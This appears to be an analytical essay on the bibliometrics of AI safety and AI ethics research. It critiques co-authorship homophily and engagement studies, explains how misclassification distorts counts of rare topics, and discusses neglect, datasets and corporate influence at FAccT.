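Homophily is the tendency of people to form links with others like themselves. In a co-authorship network, it is the share of links that join two authors from the same field. The shortest path between two authors is the fewest links that connect them.

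In a hypothetical group of six researchers, A, B and C work on safety, and all three have written papers with each other. D, E and F work on ethics. D has written with E, and E with F. The only link between the fields is a paper by C and D.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Six researchers | Roytburg and Miller's authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global homophily | Links within a field ÷ all links | 5/6 = 83% | 83.1% |
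| Safety homophily | Safety–safety links ÷ links with at least one safety author | 3/4 = 75% | 73.5% |
| Ethics homophily | Ethics–ethics links ÷ links with at least one ethics author | 2/3 = 67% | 68.2% |

The shortest path from A to F runs through C, D and E, so it has four links. Every path between the two fields includes the link between C and D.

The study's most quoted result is its global homophily of 83.1%. If authors in this network had formed links without regard to field, the figure would be about 51%, so there is clearly some clustering by field.

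### How did the mixed authors count?

Roytburg and Miller define homophily by safety–safety and ethics–ethics links, but don't say how they counted the mixed authors. Their figures show that they counted only two groups. With two groups, the safety and ethics percentages (73.5% and 68.2%) determine the global one. For every link between the fields, there must be 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 safety–safety links and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 ethics–ethics links, so global homophily is 4.91/5.91, or 83.1%, which is the published figure. The same calculation reproduces the global figures, to within rounding, for the smaller networks they made by removing the best-connected authors.

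The mixed authors can't have been left out of the network, because a network of pure authors alone would have a homophily of 100%. Suppose C, a pure safety author, and D, a pure ethics author, write a paper together. The paper must match at least one keyword to be in the corpus. If it matches a safety keyword, D is no longer pure ethics, and if it matches an ethics keyword, C is no longer pure safety. Two pure authors from different fields therefore can't share a paper in the corpus.

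The study must have assigned at least some authors who publish on both safety and ethics to a single side, most likely the one with more of their keyword matches. The version published in 2026 links to the code, so readers could check this. In any case, it can't be right that more than four in five collaborations are between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". Two authors who each have 60% safety matches and 40% ethics matches would probably count as a link within safety, even though neither works exclusively on safety.

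The method also creates some homophily, because co-authors get their labels partly from the same papers. In a simple example, a coin toss labels each paper as safety or ethics, and each researcher belongs to the field of most of their papers. Two researchers have three papers each, one of them written together. If the joint paper is labeled safety, each researcher has a 3/4 chance of ending up in safety. The chance that both end up in the same field is (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 62.5%, even though the labels are random. If two of their three papers are joint, the chance is 75%.

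Roytburg and Miller tested their result against chance by shuffling authors' labels, but this doesn't remove the effect. To do that, they would need to shuffle the papers' labels and then work out the authors' labels again. Homophily would probably still be higher than in the shuffled data, but nobody has published that comparison, so the size of the real preference is unknown.

Large teams can add to the problem, because a paper with ten authors creates 45 links from one collaboration. *What holds AI safety together?*, a network study of 200 safety papers, gives each link on a paper with n authors a weight of 1/√(n − 1), so the 45 links count as 15. Roytburg and Miller describe no correction for team size.

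They also built a network of papers, linking two papers if they share an author. Global homophily is 71.2%, but safety homophily is only 46.5%, so more than half of the links involving a safety paper lead to an ethics paper. Safety papers do cluster, since chance alone would put safety homophily at about 25%, but 46.5% is hard to reconcile with the "deeply insular" structure the abstract describes.

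### Do a few people hold the two fields together?

Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a small number of authors. The 5% with the most links, about 228 people, carry 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. (The abstract attributes the paths to 5% of papers, but the table counts authors.)

The team compared this with two random versions of the network. One keeps all the links but shuffles the safety and ethics labels among the authors. The other keeps each author's number of links but changes whom they lead to. The table shows the share of paths that the top 5% carry:

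| Best-connected authors removed | Actual network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

When the labels are shuffled, so that "safety" and "ethics" are meaningless groups, the same people still carry 86.4% of the paths between them, only 1.7 percentage points below the actual figure. The difference is statistically significant, but nearly all of the concentration arises because some authors have far more links than others. Similar people also connect researchers within a single field. *What holds AI safety together?* found that a small group of authors, many of whom had moved between universities and companies, connected much of the safety research.

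The claim that the connection is fragile has less support. Roytburg and Miller write that removing top authors hurts connectivity much more in the actual network than in the random ones, but the table shows the smallest drop in the actual network. The top authors' share falls by 37 points in the actual network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired links.

The top 1% of authors, about 46 people, carry 58.0% of the paths at first and 0.0% after 100 authors are removed. The share also falls to 0.0% in the random networks, presumably because the 100 include everyone in the top 1%. Paths may still run through the remaining authors. The table records who carries the paths, not how many remain, so it doesn't support the blogger bradleclerc's conclusion in *Closing the Gap* that connectivity between the fields disappears.

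### Are ethics authors closer to each other than to safety authors?

Roytburg and Miller also calculated how many pairs of authors a short chain of joint papers would connect:

| Links allowed | Safety–safety pairs | Ethics–ethics pairs | Safety–ethics pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within three links, pairs from different fields are the least likely to be connected. Within five, an ethics author is more likely to be connected to a random safety author than to another random ethics author. Safety authors are more tightly connected to each other than ethics authors are, perhaps because ethics authors work on subjects as different as facial recognition and copyright. The study compares cross-field pairs with the average of the two kinds of same-field pair, which hides this difference. Even in that comparison,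 the gap at seven links isn't statistically significant.

The team also reports that random labels would connect 21.5% of safety–ethics pairs within five links, compared with the actual 16.9%. That benchmark looks too high. Shuffling two labels among a fixed set of authors should produce an average of the three figures in the five-link row, weighted by the number of pairs of each kind. For the 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors, that average is about 18.6%. It would reach 21.5% only if more than four fifths of the authors were in safety. The benchmark may be higher because the shuffle also gave labels to mixed authors, who tend to have more papers and so more links. Compared with 18.6%, the actual figure is 1.7 percentage points lower, instead of 4.6.

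The figures suggest that people in the two fields are somewhat less likely to work together directly, and that short chains of co-authors connect them a little less often than if the field labels were assigned at random.

### How the labels divide the ultimate-value question

All these results depend on what counts as safety and what counts as ethics. "Explainability" and "AI transparency" are safety keywords, but "transparency" is an ethics keyword. A FAccT paper on how to explain loan refusals to applicants could count as pure safety if "explainability" is its only match, although hand coders would put it under transparency, one of the conference's founding subjects. The safety list also includes "testing" and "validation", which can appear in a paper on almost any machine-learning system.

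The language model that checked the papers followed written definitions. Safety meant the technical challenge of making advanced systems reliable and getting them to behave as intended, including value alignment. Ethics meant the social, moral and philosophical implications of AI, including its moral status. The model had to choose one category for each paper it kept.

The ultimate-value question falls on both sides of this line:

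| Subject of a paper | Category under these definitions |
|---|---|
| How to make a superhuman AI follow the values its developers chose | Safety, as value alignment |
| Which values a superhuman AI should follow | Safety, as value alignment, or ethics, as a moral question |
| Whether a superhuman AI's own interests should count | Ethics, as moral status |

Two philosophers who disagree about whether a superhuman AI should give weight to its own welfare could be placed in different fields, although they work on the same question. A philosopher who wrote about both values and moral status could look like a rare link between the fields, even if all of that work was on one subject.

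In practice, the keywords decide the final labels, which makes the result even less predictable. The published lists contain neither "superintelligence" nor "human values", so the hypothetical paper arguing that a superhuman AI should promote the welfare of every creature able to suffer might match no keywords and be excluded. If it mentioned existential risk in passing, it could be labelled pure safety, and a passing mention of machine ethics could get it labelled pure ethics. The study therefore can't show whether work on ultimate values connects the two fields or belongs to neither.

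### Unexplained results in the filter

Roytburg and Miller tested their keywords on 75 safety papers, 75 ethics papers and 75 unrelated ones. The safety keywords found 90.7% of the safety papers, and the ethics keywords found 80% of the ethics papers. Both rates are probably too high for the literature as a whole, because the test papers came from the same surveys as the keywords.

The keywords also matched many unrelated test papers from the machine learning conference NeurIPS, with false-positive rates of 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics. These rates can't describe ordinary machine-learning papers, because only 1,970 of the conference's 15,407 papers (12.8%) passed the keyword search. If 56% of them had matched an ethics keyword, more than 8,600 would have passed.

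The false positives may have been mostly safety papers that matched ethics keywords and ethics papers that matched safety keywords, but then much more than 9.5% of the corpus should be mixed. The keywords may also have changed after the test, since the published lists contain only about 80 terms each instead of 114 and 102. The study doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

The language model then kept 602 of the 613 ICLR papers that matched keywords (98%), but only 1,038 of the 1,970 from NeurIPS (53%), although both are general machine learning conferences. The papers it kept make up similar shares of all papers at the two conferences, 5.7% for ICLR and 6.7% for NeurIPS, so the keyword search may have worked differently for each.

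To check the language model, two people judged 120 of its decisions themselves. The study reports their agreement as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 and mentions 111 examples. But 111 out of 120 is exactly 0.925, so this appears to be raw agreement, without kappa's correction for chance. If each person had accepted half the papers, kappa would be 0.85. If each had accepted 90%, it would be about 0.58.

### Do papers engage with the other field?

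Researchers can read and discuss each other's work without writing papers together. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh looked for this kind of contact in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They classified most papers as ethics or safety by conference, laboratory or author instead of by keyword.

A language model scored 3,536 papers on how much they engaged with tensions between AI ethics and AI safety and how far they integrated the two fields' concerns. It placed 95.4% in a category called "disengagement". Of the other 163 papers, 72 discussed both fields' concerns without connecting them closely, 59 integrated them, and 32 rejected the other field's approach. About 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field.

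Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions, but a paper can score low without any such refusal. For example, a paper on how to stop small changes to an image from fooling a classifier has little reason to discuss the politics of AI ethics. The study also doesn't compare ethics and safety with another pair of fields, so readers can't tell whether 95.4% is unusual.

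The two researchers checked 272 of the model's classifications. Their agreement with the model was low at first, with kappas of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. These rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores. Disengagement is common enough that it would still be the majority category if there were moderate errors, but the split among the other 163 papers is less certain.

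Values are one of the main subjects where the fields meet. Moral reasoning was a topic in 18 of the 59 papers that brought the fields together (31%), compared with about 10% of the disengaged papers. None of the 59 dealt with technical robustness, a topic in 20% of the disengaged papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh explain that papers connecting the fields use safety methods, such as training a model on written principles, to address questions such as whose values a system should have. The 18 papers on moral reasoning are a sensible place to start looking for work on the ultimate-value question, although a strict coder would exclude any that concern only current chatbots.

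The reasons for the separation are less clear. Roytburg and Miller suggest two disputes: whether concern about existential risk takes money and attention away from people AI already harms, and whether AI ethics recommendations are too vague for engineers to use. Co-authorship data can't test either explanation.

Differences in training may also separate researchers. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Technical researchers reported working across disciplines less often than others. Computer scientists may therefore work mostly with each other, whether they study bias or loss of control. The study recruited mainly through a conference for both fields, so its sample probably overrepresents people who already wanted contact with the other field. Only ten of the 93 worked mainly on normative questions,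 too few to show whether people who write about AI's values stay within one field.

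## How wrong can a count of a rare topic be?

The measured share of a rare topic can be three times the true share even if the coder wrongly accepts only one unrelated paper in 50. The count can also be zero when several papers qualify. The same errors would hardly change the measured share of a common topic such as fairness.

### A few false positives among many papers

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 papers address the ultimate-value question, which is a true share of 1%. A coder, who could be a person or a program, recognises 90% of these papers. This rate is the coder's sensitivity. The coder also accepts 2% of the papers that don't qualify, which is the false-positive rate. (These error rates are invented for illustration, as are all others below that have no named source.)

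The coder finds 9 of the 10 papers and wrongly adds about 20 of the other 990. The count comes to 29 papers, or 2.9%, and more than two thirds of them don't belong there. The general formula is:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

For a topic with a true share of 60%, the same coder would report 54.8%, which is a little low but good enough for most purposes. False positives distort the count of a rare topic more because there are more unrelated papers that can be wrongly counted.

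Companies that look for rare content have the same problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. If the true share and the false-positive rate are both 0.1%, about half of the model's hits are wrong. The Pinterest team therefore writes its prompts mainly to reduce false positives.

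Errors can also lower a count. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), a test on Bengali social media, language models missed about 80% of the posts that people had labelled hateful and 75% of those labelled sarcastic. If 1% of papers covered a topic, a coder who missed 80% of those papers and included no wrong ones would report 0.2%.

### Can a formula correct the count?

A team that knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true share:

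true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, this gives (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 1%. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to correct for medical tests that misdiagnose some people. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain when it fails:

- If the sensitivity equals the false-positive rate, the formula divides by zero. The coder accepts qualifying and unrelated papers equally often, so the labels carry no information.
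- If the observed share is below the false-positive rate, the result is negative. An observed share of 1.5% with a false-positive rate of 2% gives −0.6%.
- If the error rates come from a different kind of material, the result can look reasonable and still be wrong. A false-positive rate measured on machine learning papers may be far too low for philosophy papers, which discuss values more often.

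Small mistakes in estimating the error rates also matter. If the team in the example estimated the false-positive rate at 2.5%, it would calculate a true share of 0.4%. If it estimated 1.5%, it would calculate 1.6%. Measuring a rate of 2% to within half a percentage point requires about 3,000 papers unrelated to the topic. FAccT and AIES together published only about 2,300 papers of any kind between 2018 and mid-2026.

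Edwards and colleagues give an example from a health survey in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are consistent with anything from zero to nearly 10%. Most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the false-positive rate on only 32 people without the virus.

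The formula doesn't help if the coder finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports on a language model that checked the work of AI agents and flagged no defects in a batch where people confirmed 23, and no correction could recover those 23.

For a rare topic, having people read every paper the coder flagged is better than correcting the total afterwards. This removes most false positives, but it doesn't find the papers the coder missed, which is a harder problem.

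### Errors in keyword lists and topic models

Some teams check their keywords by reading the articles each one returns. For *Constructing the Field of Philanthropic and Nonprofit Studies* (2026), three raters judged up to 100 articles for each of 30 keywords. They judged 99% of the articles for "social economy" relevant, but only 72% of those for "social economies". The raters disagreed about the plural, accepting 15, 27 and 16 of its 27 articles, and the team dropped that keyword.

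This kind of check can't find relevant papers that contain none of the keywords. To estimate how many there are, a team needs a set of relevant papers that it found independently of the keywords. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* took its test papers and its keywords from the same surveys.

The choice of keywords can also favour one side of a debate. Authors who want AI to follow human wishes might write about "alignment", while authors who want it to consider animals might write about "moral status". A search for "alignment" alone would miss many papers by the second group, making the topic look rarer and more one-sided than it is. *A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems* (2022) cites evidence that people are unreliable at writing keyword lists and that different lists can lead to very different conclusions.

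Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Reliability of Topic Modeling*, show that a topic model's results can vary with the random values from which the program starts, and that the usual reliability check misses important parts of this variation. Other checks test whether the topics make sense to people. In one, described in *Thematic Analysis of 18 Years of PERC Proceedings using Natural Language Processing* (2020), researchers add an unrelated word to a topic's word list and see whether people can spot it.

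A model could pass that test on every topic and still have no topic for the subject a researcher cares about. *A Topic Coverage Approach to Evaluation of Topic Models* (2020) provides a better test for rare subjects, which starts with topics that experts have defined and checks whether the model finds them.

### How accurate are language models as coders?

Language models can read far more papers than people can, but their accuracy varies a lot between tasks. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers' reports were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (87%) and wrongly judged 3 of the 94 other pairs to be similar (3.2%). A classifier with those error rates would report that 4% of papers cover a topic when only 1% do. Classifying papers is a different task, so the actual error could be smaller or larger.

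A correct total doesn't show that the labels are correct. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small open models label 500 tweets, 43% of which people had marked as hate speech. One model, Zephyr, also marked exactly 43%, but it missed about 68 of the 215 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 68 of the other 285, so the errors cancelled out. The other two models marked 71% and 75% of the tweets as hate speech. Larger models may make fewer errors, but those errors could also cancel out.

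Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies. Even the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses. The type of task explained 21% of the variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion, and the wording of the prompt explained less than 1%. They tested whether statistical relationships held, not whether shares were correct, and their models are older than those in the newest counts. Still, the results are a reason to test a model on the topic being counted instead of relying on its record elsewhere.

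Many researchers don't test their models well enough. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) found 50 measurements by language models in 27 papers from leading journals. For 29 of the measurements, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it, and for eight they reported no validation. One study checked only 50 of 68,000 posts. If 1% of those posts were about a topic, a random sample of 50 would include none of them 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), and the check then couldn't show how many the model missed.

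*Whose Safety?* did more than most studies to check its labels. A second language model relabeled samples of the papers, and one author judged the cases where the two models disagreed. She sided with the first model in 96 of 131 cases (73%). This check can't find mistakes that both models made.

### Two coders who agree on 98.8% of papers

Human coders make errors too, and high agreement can hide them. Suppose that two pairs of coders each label 500 papers:

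| | Coders A and B | Coders C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Papers both coders mark | 4 | 0 |
| Papers only one coder marks | 3 each | 3 each |
| Papers neither marks | 490 | 494 |
| Raw agreement | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A and B each mark seven papers, or 1.4%. By chance, they would agree on 0.014² + 0.986² = 97.2% of the papers, nearly all of them papers that neither marks. Kappa is therefore (0.988 − 0.972) / (1 − 0.972) ≈ 0.57. C and D have the same raw agreement, 98.8%, although they never mark the same paper.

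Some statisticians distrust kappa for rare labels because it can be low even when raw agreement is high. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* suggests Gwet's AC1 as an alternative, since rare labels affect it less, but warns that its values can't be compared with kappa's. AC1 is the worse choice for checking a count of a rare topic. It gives both pairs 0.99 because they agree that hundreds of papers are irrelevant.

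Kappa is also unstable with so few papers. If A changed one label to match B's, their kappa would rise from 0.57 to 0.66. The numbers of papers are the most informative figures. A and B marked ten papers between them, and both marked four of those, so the topic's share is 0.8% if both must agree and 2% if one is enough.

### What zero papers out of 526 can prove

Suppose a team reads 526 papers and none meets the test. If the papers are a random sample from a much larger literature in which a share p meets it, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)⁵²⁶. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%, so that is the 95% upper bound on the true share. *Missing data as data* gives a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper bound at about 3/n after zero hits in n cases. Here that is 3/526, or about 0.6%.

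The bound is unnecessary if the team has read everything it wants to describe. Birhane and colleagues analysed 526 papers, but they had read all 535 that FAccT and AIES published from 2018 to 2021. If they had applied the test and found nothing, they could have been wrong about those conferences and years only because of coding errors or the nine papers they left out of the analysis. They couldn't have used the 0.6% bound for AI ethics as a whole, because papers from two conferences aren't a random sample of the field.

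A census, or full count, removes sampling error but not coding errors. Statisticians normally reduce the margin of error when a sample includes much of the population, to zero for a census. *Enhanced Inference for Finite Population Sampling-Based Prevalence Estimation with Misclassification Errors* (2023) points out that this correction doesn't apply directly if some labels are wrong. For example, if five of the 526 papers qualified and a coder had a 20% chance of recognising each one, the coder would miss all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

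*Whose Safety?* found no mention of Black communities in the abstracts of 2,182 safety papers and gives an upper bound of 0.18% for the share that mention them. The study covers nearly every main-track paper from its ten conferences, so missed mentions are a bigger concern than sampling error. The authors acknowledge that the bound doesn't account for classification errors. In checks across safety and ethics papers, the human reviewer found four errors in this label, all of them mentions the study had missed.

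### One set of papers, six shares

Coders who make no mistakes can still report different shares if they include different papers. Take an invented set of 1,000 papers from 2018 to 2025. Ethics conferences published 600 of them in English, and philosophy journals published 200 in English and 200 in other languages. Forty of the 1,000 papers address the ultimate-value question, and 16 of those have it as their main topic.

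| What the team counts | Papers that qualify | All papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers, several labels each | 40 | 1,000 | 4.0% |
| All papers, one label each | 16 | 1,000 | 1.6% |
| English papers | 22 | 800 | 2.8% |
| Philosophy journals | 34 | 400 | 8.5% |
| Ethics conferences | 6 | 600 | 1.0% |
| Ethics conferences, 2018–2021 | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |

The highest share is 17 times the lowest, and every figure is correct for the papers it describes. The last share could be zero if the team allowed only one label per paper and the one qualifying paper was mainly about regulation.

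Counts also vary with the database searched, because databases leave out some conference papers. Scopus lacked 123 of 2,088 computer systems papers (6%) that Google Scholar had, according to *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023). *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings* (2019) notes that Scopus and Web of Science each include many proceedings that the other lacks. A short search found no study from 2025 or 2026 of how well the databases cover conferences, so these gaps may have narrowed.

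If papers are missing at random, a topic's count falls but its share of all papers stays about the same. A missing conference or year can change the share. Databases can also count the same work twice if it appeared both at a conference and in a journal, as *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) describes. If a topic has only ten papers, two duplicates raise its count by a fifth.

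### How to count the ultimate-value question

To make a sound count, researchers would start with every full paper in the official FAccT and AIES proceedings since 2018, about 2,300 papers. This avoids gaps in databases and sampling error. They should give the topic's share of papers separately for each conference and year. They could count philosophy journals too, but should report them separately, since a combined share would mostly depend on how many journals they chose.

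The codebook should split the test into parts. For each paper, coders would record whether it argues about which values an AI should serve, whether it argues about whose values those should be, and whether it concerns highly capable AI. They would also record whether this is the paper's main topic. For example, a paper on a citizens' panel that writes a chatbot's rules would get a yes on the question of whose values and a no on highly capable AI. The team could then calculate both a strict and a lenient share from the same labels.

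Coders should copy out the passage that justifies each "yes", just as the language model in *Whose Safety?* had to copy the phrase showing how an abstract dealt with race. The codebook needs worked examples of borderline papers, and label names that don't sound like quality grades. The team should choose its practice papers deliberately, because if the true share is 1%, a random sample of 100 would include only about one paper that qualifies.

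One coder would then read all the titles and abstracts, while a language model read the full texts with instructions to keep any paper that might qualify. At five minutes per abstract, the coder would need about 190 hours. Two coders would read in full every paper that either the first coder or the model picked, and label it without seeing each other's labels or the model's. Hiding the model's labels matters because people may defer to a model's reasons, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh may have done when they checked their model's scores for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. The team should report kappa, as well as how many papers both coders marked, how many only one marked and how many neither did.

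Next, the two coders should read a random sample of the rejected papers in full. Suppose 300 papers pass the first stage, 20 of them qualify, and the coders read 600 of the 2,000 rejected papers. If ten of the rejected papers qualified, the sample would have only about a 3% chance of missing all ten (0.7¹⁰). So if the coders find none, the total is probably between 20 and 29 papers, or 0.9% to 1.3% of the corpus. If they find two, the best estimate is that about seven of the rejected papers qualify.

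A small audit can leave a wide range of possible counts. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh checked all 172 papers that their model had first placed in the three rare categories, but only 100 of the roughly 3,360 others. Even if the model had classified all 100 correctly, it could have misclassified up to 3% of the others, or about 100 papers, compared with a final count of 163 for the three rare categories.

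The team could make the audit more efficient by checking a larger share of the papers most likely to qualify. Dobi and colleagues do this with content that another model rates as risky, which gives them samples with 6 to 11 times as many violations. They then weight each item to keep the estimate unbiased. In this audit, coders could read half of the rejected philosophy papers and a quarter of the rest, then count each qualifying philosophy paper as two and each other qualifying paper as four.

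Finally, the team should publish the full list of papers with both coders' original labels, the final labels and the passages that justify them. It should also publish the prompt, the exact version of the language model and the model's error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also recommends stating whether a share is corrected and which kinds of error its confidence interval covers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh already publish their labelled papers and code. A reader who disagreed with the team's label for the citizens' panel could then change it in the list and recalculate the share without reading 2,300 papers.

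## Does a small share of papers mean that a question is neglected?

A small share of papers doesn't by itself mean that a question is neglected, because a neglected question is one that gets less work than it should. Suppose a full count found that 1% of FAccT and AIES papers address the ultimate-value question. Whether that is too little depends on how much the answer matters, how much another paper would help, and how much people work on the question elsewhere.

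### From a share to neglect

A simple model shows how these premises combine. If every doubling of the number of papers on a question is worth the same amount, then:

value of the next paper ≈ importance × tractability / number of papers so far

Tractability is how much progress researchers can make by working on the question. Suppose there are 600 papers on fairness and 20 on the ultimate-value question, and the two subjects are equally important and tractable. The next paper on ultimate values is then worth 30 times as much as the next one on fairness. That advantage disappears if fairness is 30 times as important, or if philosophers have published another 580 papers on ultimate values in their own journals. If nobody can make progress on the question yet, another paper is worth nothing, however few there are. (The model is crude. The first papers on a new subject can be worth less than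 later ones, because researchers have to agree on terms first.)

A count of papers can easily miss work published elsewhere. VALE, a workshop on values in AI that met for the fourth time in 2026, invites papers on how to combine people's values and resolve conflicts between them. But it describes its field as value engineering, so many of its papers may be about building values into systems rather than about which values are right.

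People who agree on a count can still disagree about all the other premises. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (AIES 2020), Prunkl and Whittlestone distinguish two kinds of disagreement behind researchers' priorities. Some disagreements are about ethics, such as whether people owe more to those alive today than to future generations, or whether they should help the worst off first. Others are about facts, such as how fast AI will advance and whether anyone can usefully influence its effects.

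Prunkl and Whittlestone also describe a dispute in which the two sides missed each other's point. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a survey of experts to argue that superhuman AI was not coming soon and that fears of it were therefore misplaced. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Nick Bostrom's argument for concern did not depend on it coming soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the real disagreement was about how important and tractable it is to work on the risks today.

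### When a share falls and the number rises

AI ethics was still "something of a niche topic" when AIES first met in 2018, according to the programme chairs of AIES (2025). The conference had about 60 papers that year and 238 in 2025. Suppose that 6 papers addressed the ultimate-value question in 2018 and 12 did in 2025. The question's share would have fallen from about 10% to 5%, even though the number of papers on it had doubled.

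The number of papers on a topic is usually a better guide to neglect than their share, because it shows how much work a new researcher can build on. The share better measures how likely someone at a conference is to come across the topic. A falling share doesn't show that other topics displaced it, since a growing conference can add papers on new subjects without publishing fewer on old ones.

### What the conferences ask for

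FAccT describes itself as particularly seeking to evaluate technical solutions "with respect to existing problems" and to ground research in existing legal requirements (reproduced by Brown University, 2025). A paper on an AI that nobody has built has no existing problems or legal requirements to start from. Together with FAccT's 2026 rule against purely hypothetical work, this focus could explain a low share of such papers at FAccT even if many people were writing on the subject. It would be a poor explanation for a low share at AIES, which invited papers on human-level AI from the start.

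Counts of published papers also can't distinguish rejected work from work that nobody submitted. The count for papers on ultimate values would be zero whether reviewers had rejected ten of them or nobody had written any. Rejections would suggest that authors need another conference, but if no papers existed, the field would probably need more people to write about the topic.

Both conferences welcome philosophers. FAccT invites work from the humanities for 2027, along with computer science, engineering, law and the social sciences. AIES picks its programme co-chairs from fields that include ethics and philosophy, according to the *Proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2025). But from 2018 to 2020, most authors at the two conferences came from computer science or AI. FAccT's programme chairs (2025) acknowledged that researchers who combine disciplines have difficulty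 placing their work, so an open invitation may not change who submits.

### Datasets and countries

Ready-made data can make some questions much easier to study than others. For *WEIRD FAccTs*, Ali Akbar Septiandri and three colleagues reviewed the 416 papers FAccT published from 2018 to 2022 and analysed the 128 with human participants whose countries they could identify. Of these, 90 (70%) used only off-the-shelf datasets, 35 (27%) used only data their authors had collected, and three used both. The three most used datasets were the same as in the hand count for 2018 to 2021: Adult Income (23 papers), COMPAS (21) and German Credit (13).

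A researcher can download one of these datasets and compare a model's errors for two groups without recruiting participants, but no dataset contains the correct values for a superhuman AI. Easy access to data therefore probably increases the number of papers on group fairness. But researchers may also look for data on discrimination because they already want to study it, and the counts can't distinguish between these two explanations.

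The study's main finding is about where participants live. In 108 of the 128 papers (84%), all of them came from Western countries, and in 63% they all came from the United States. Only nine papers (7%) used exclusively non-Western participants. Western countries have less than 12% of the world's population, so the imbalance is clear. The team also calculated a ratio for each country:

papers ratio = country's share of papers / country's share of world population

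A ratio of 1 means that a country appears in proportion to its population. The United States has a ratio of 10.85 and India 0.20. Iceland has 93.79 because of a single paper, so the ratio means little for small countries.

These ratios can be judged against countries' populations. There is no similar standard for what share of papers a topic such as the ultimate-value question ought to have, so a claim that it is neglected has to rest on an argument about its importance.

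Where researchers and participants live can affect which problems they notice. In India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, for example, a woman may find it socially unacceptable to refuse to share her phone. A screen lock then gives her little privacy, and private browsing may help more. Researchers who assume that each phone has one user might never ask about this.

*WEIRD FAccTs* counts participants, though, and doesn't measure any such effect on topics. It also leaves out the 288 papers without suitable human data, which would include most purely philosophical ones. The 128 papers had authors in 20 countries. The team found no significant link between how many countries a paper's authors worked in and how educated, industrialised, rich or democratic the participants' countries were. But only 32 of the papers had authors from more than one country, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

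### Companies at FAccT

Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, argue that technology companies use FAccT to show their commitment to ethics while the conference neglects people whom algorithms harm. They found that at least one member of its Executive Committee and nine members of its Steering Committee worked for technology firms, but they don't give the size of either committee. Of the 11 sponsors they list for 2021, six were technology companies, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, and most of the others were foundations. The list doesn't show how much each sponsor paid.

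Their main example is a 2021 FAccT paper that audited hiring software from a company called Pymetrics. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive. The company also funded the university researchers and set the scope of the audit. The researchers tested the software against a standard from US employment guidelines, under which each group's selection rate must be at least four fifths of the highest group's rate. For example, if 50% of men pass, at least 40% of women must pass.

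The software met the standard, and Pymetrics later advertised it as "independently audited". The paper disclosed the funding and the limits on the audit, but Young and colleagues object that it accepted the company's narrow definition of fairness. They disclose their own social relationship with the founder of a Pymetrics competitor.

Funding can affect which topics a field studies even if every study is sound. Young and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which paid for research on subjects that didn't threaten it, such as the link between heredity and cancer. Technology companies could likewise fund good research on fairness measures but none on whether employers should use hiring software at all.

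The evidence from FAccT is much weaker than the evidence from medicine, where many studies have compared the results of sponsored and independent research. Young and colleagues did not compare the topics of company-funded papers with those of other papers. Without that comparison, a critic could attribute almost any result to corporate influence. A large number of papers on fairness measures could be explained by companies' preference for technical fixes, and a large number on superintelligence by their wish to draw attention away from their current products. FAccT began collecting more detailed funding disclosures in 2022, so researchers could now make the comparison.

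FAccT, which published the paper by Young and colleagues, includes criticism of companies despite corporate influence. Its 2025 programme had a session on corporate capture in military AI, though in a side track that Young and colleagues consider too marginal. In 2026 it hosted a paper on the political economy of AI, which boyd (2026) describes in *New Paper Alert (plus a fun talk involving youth + AI)* as an attempt to separate AI technology from the economic project behind it.

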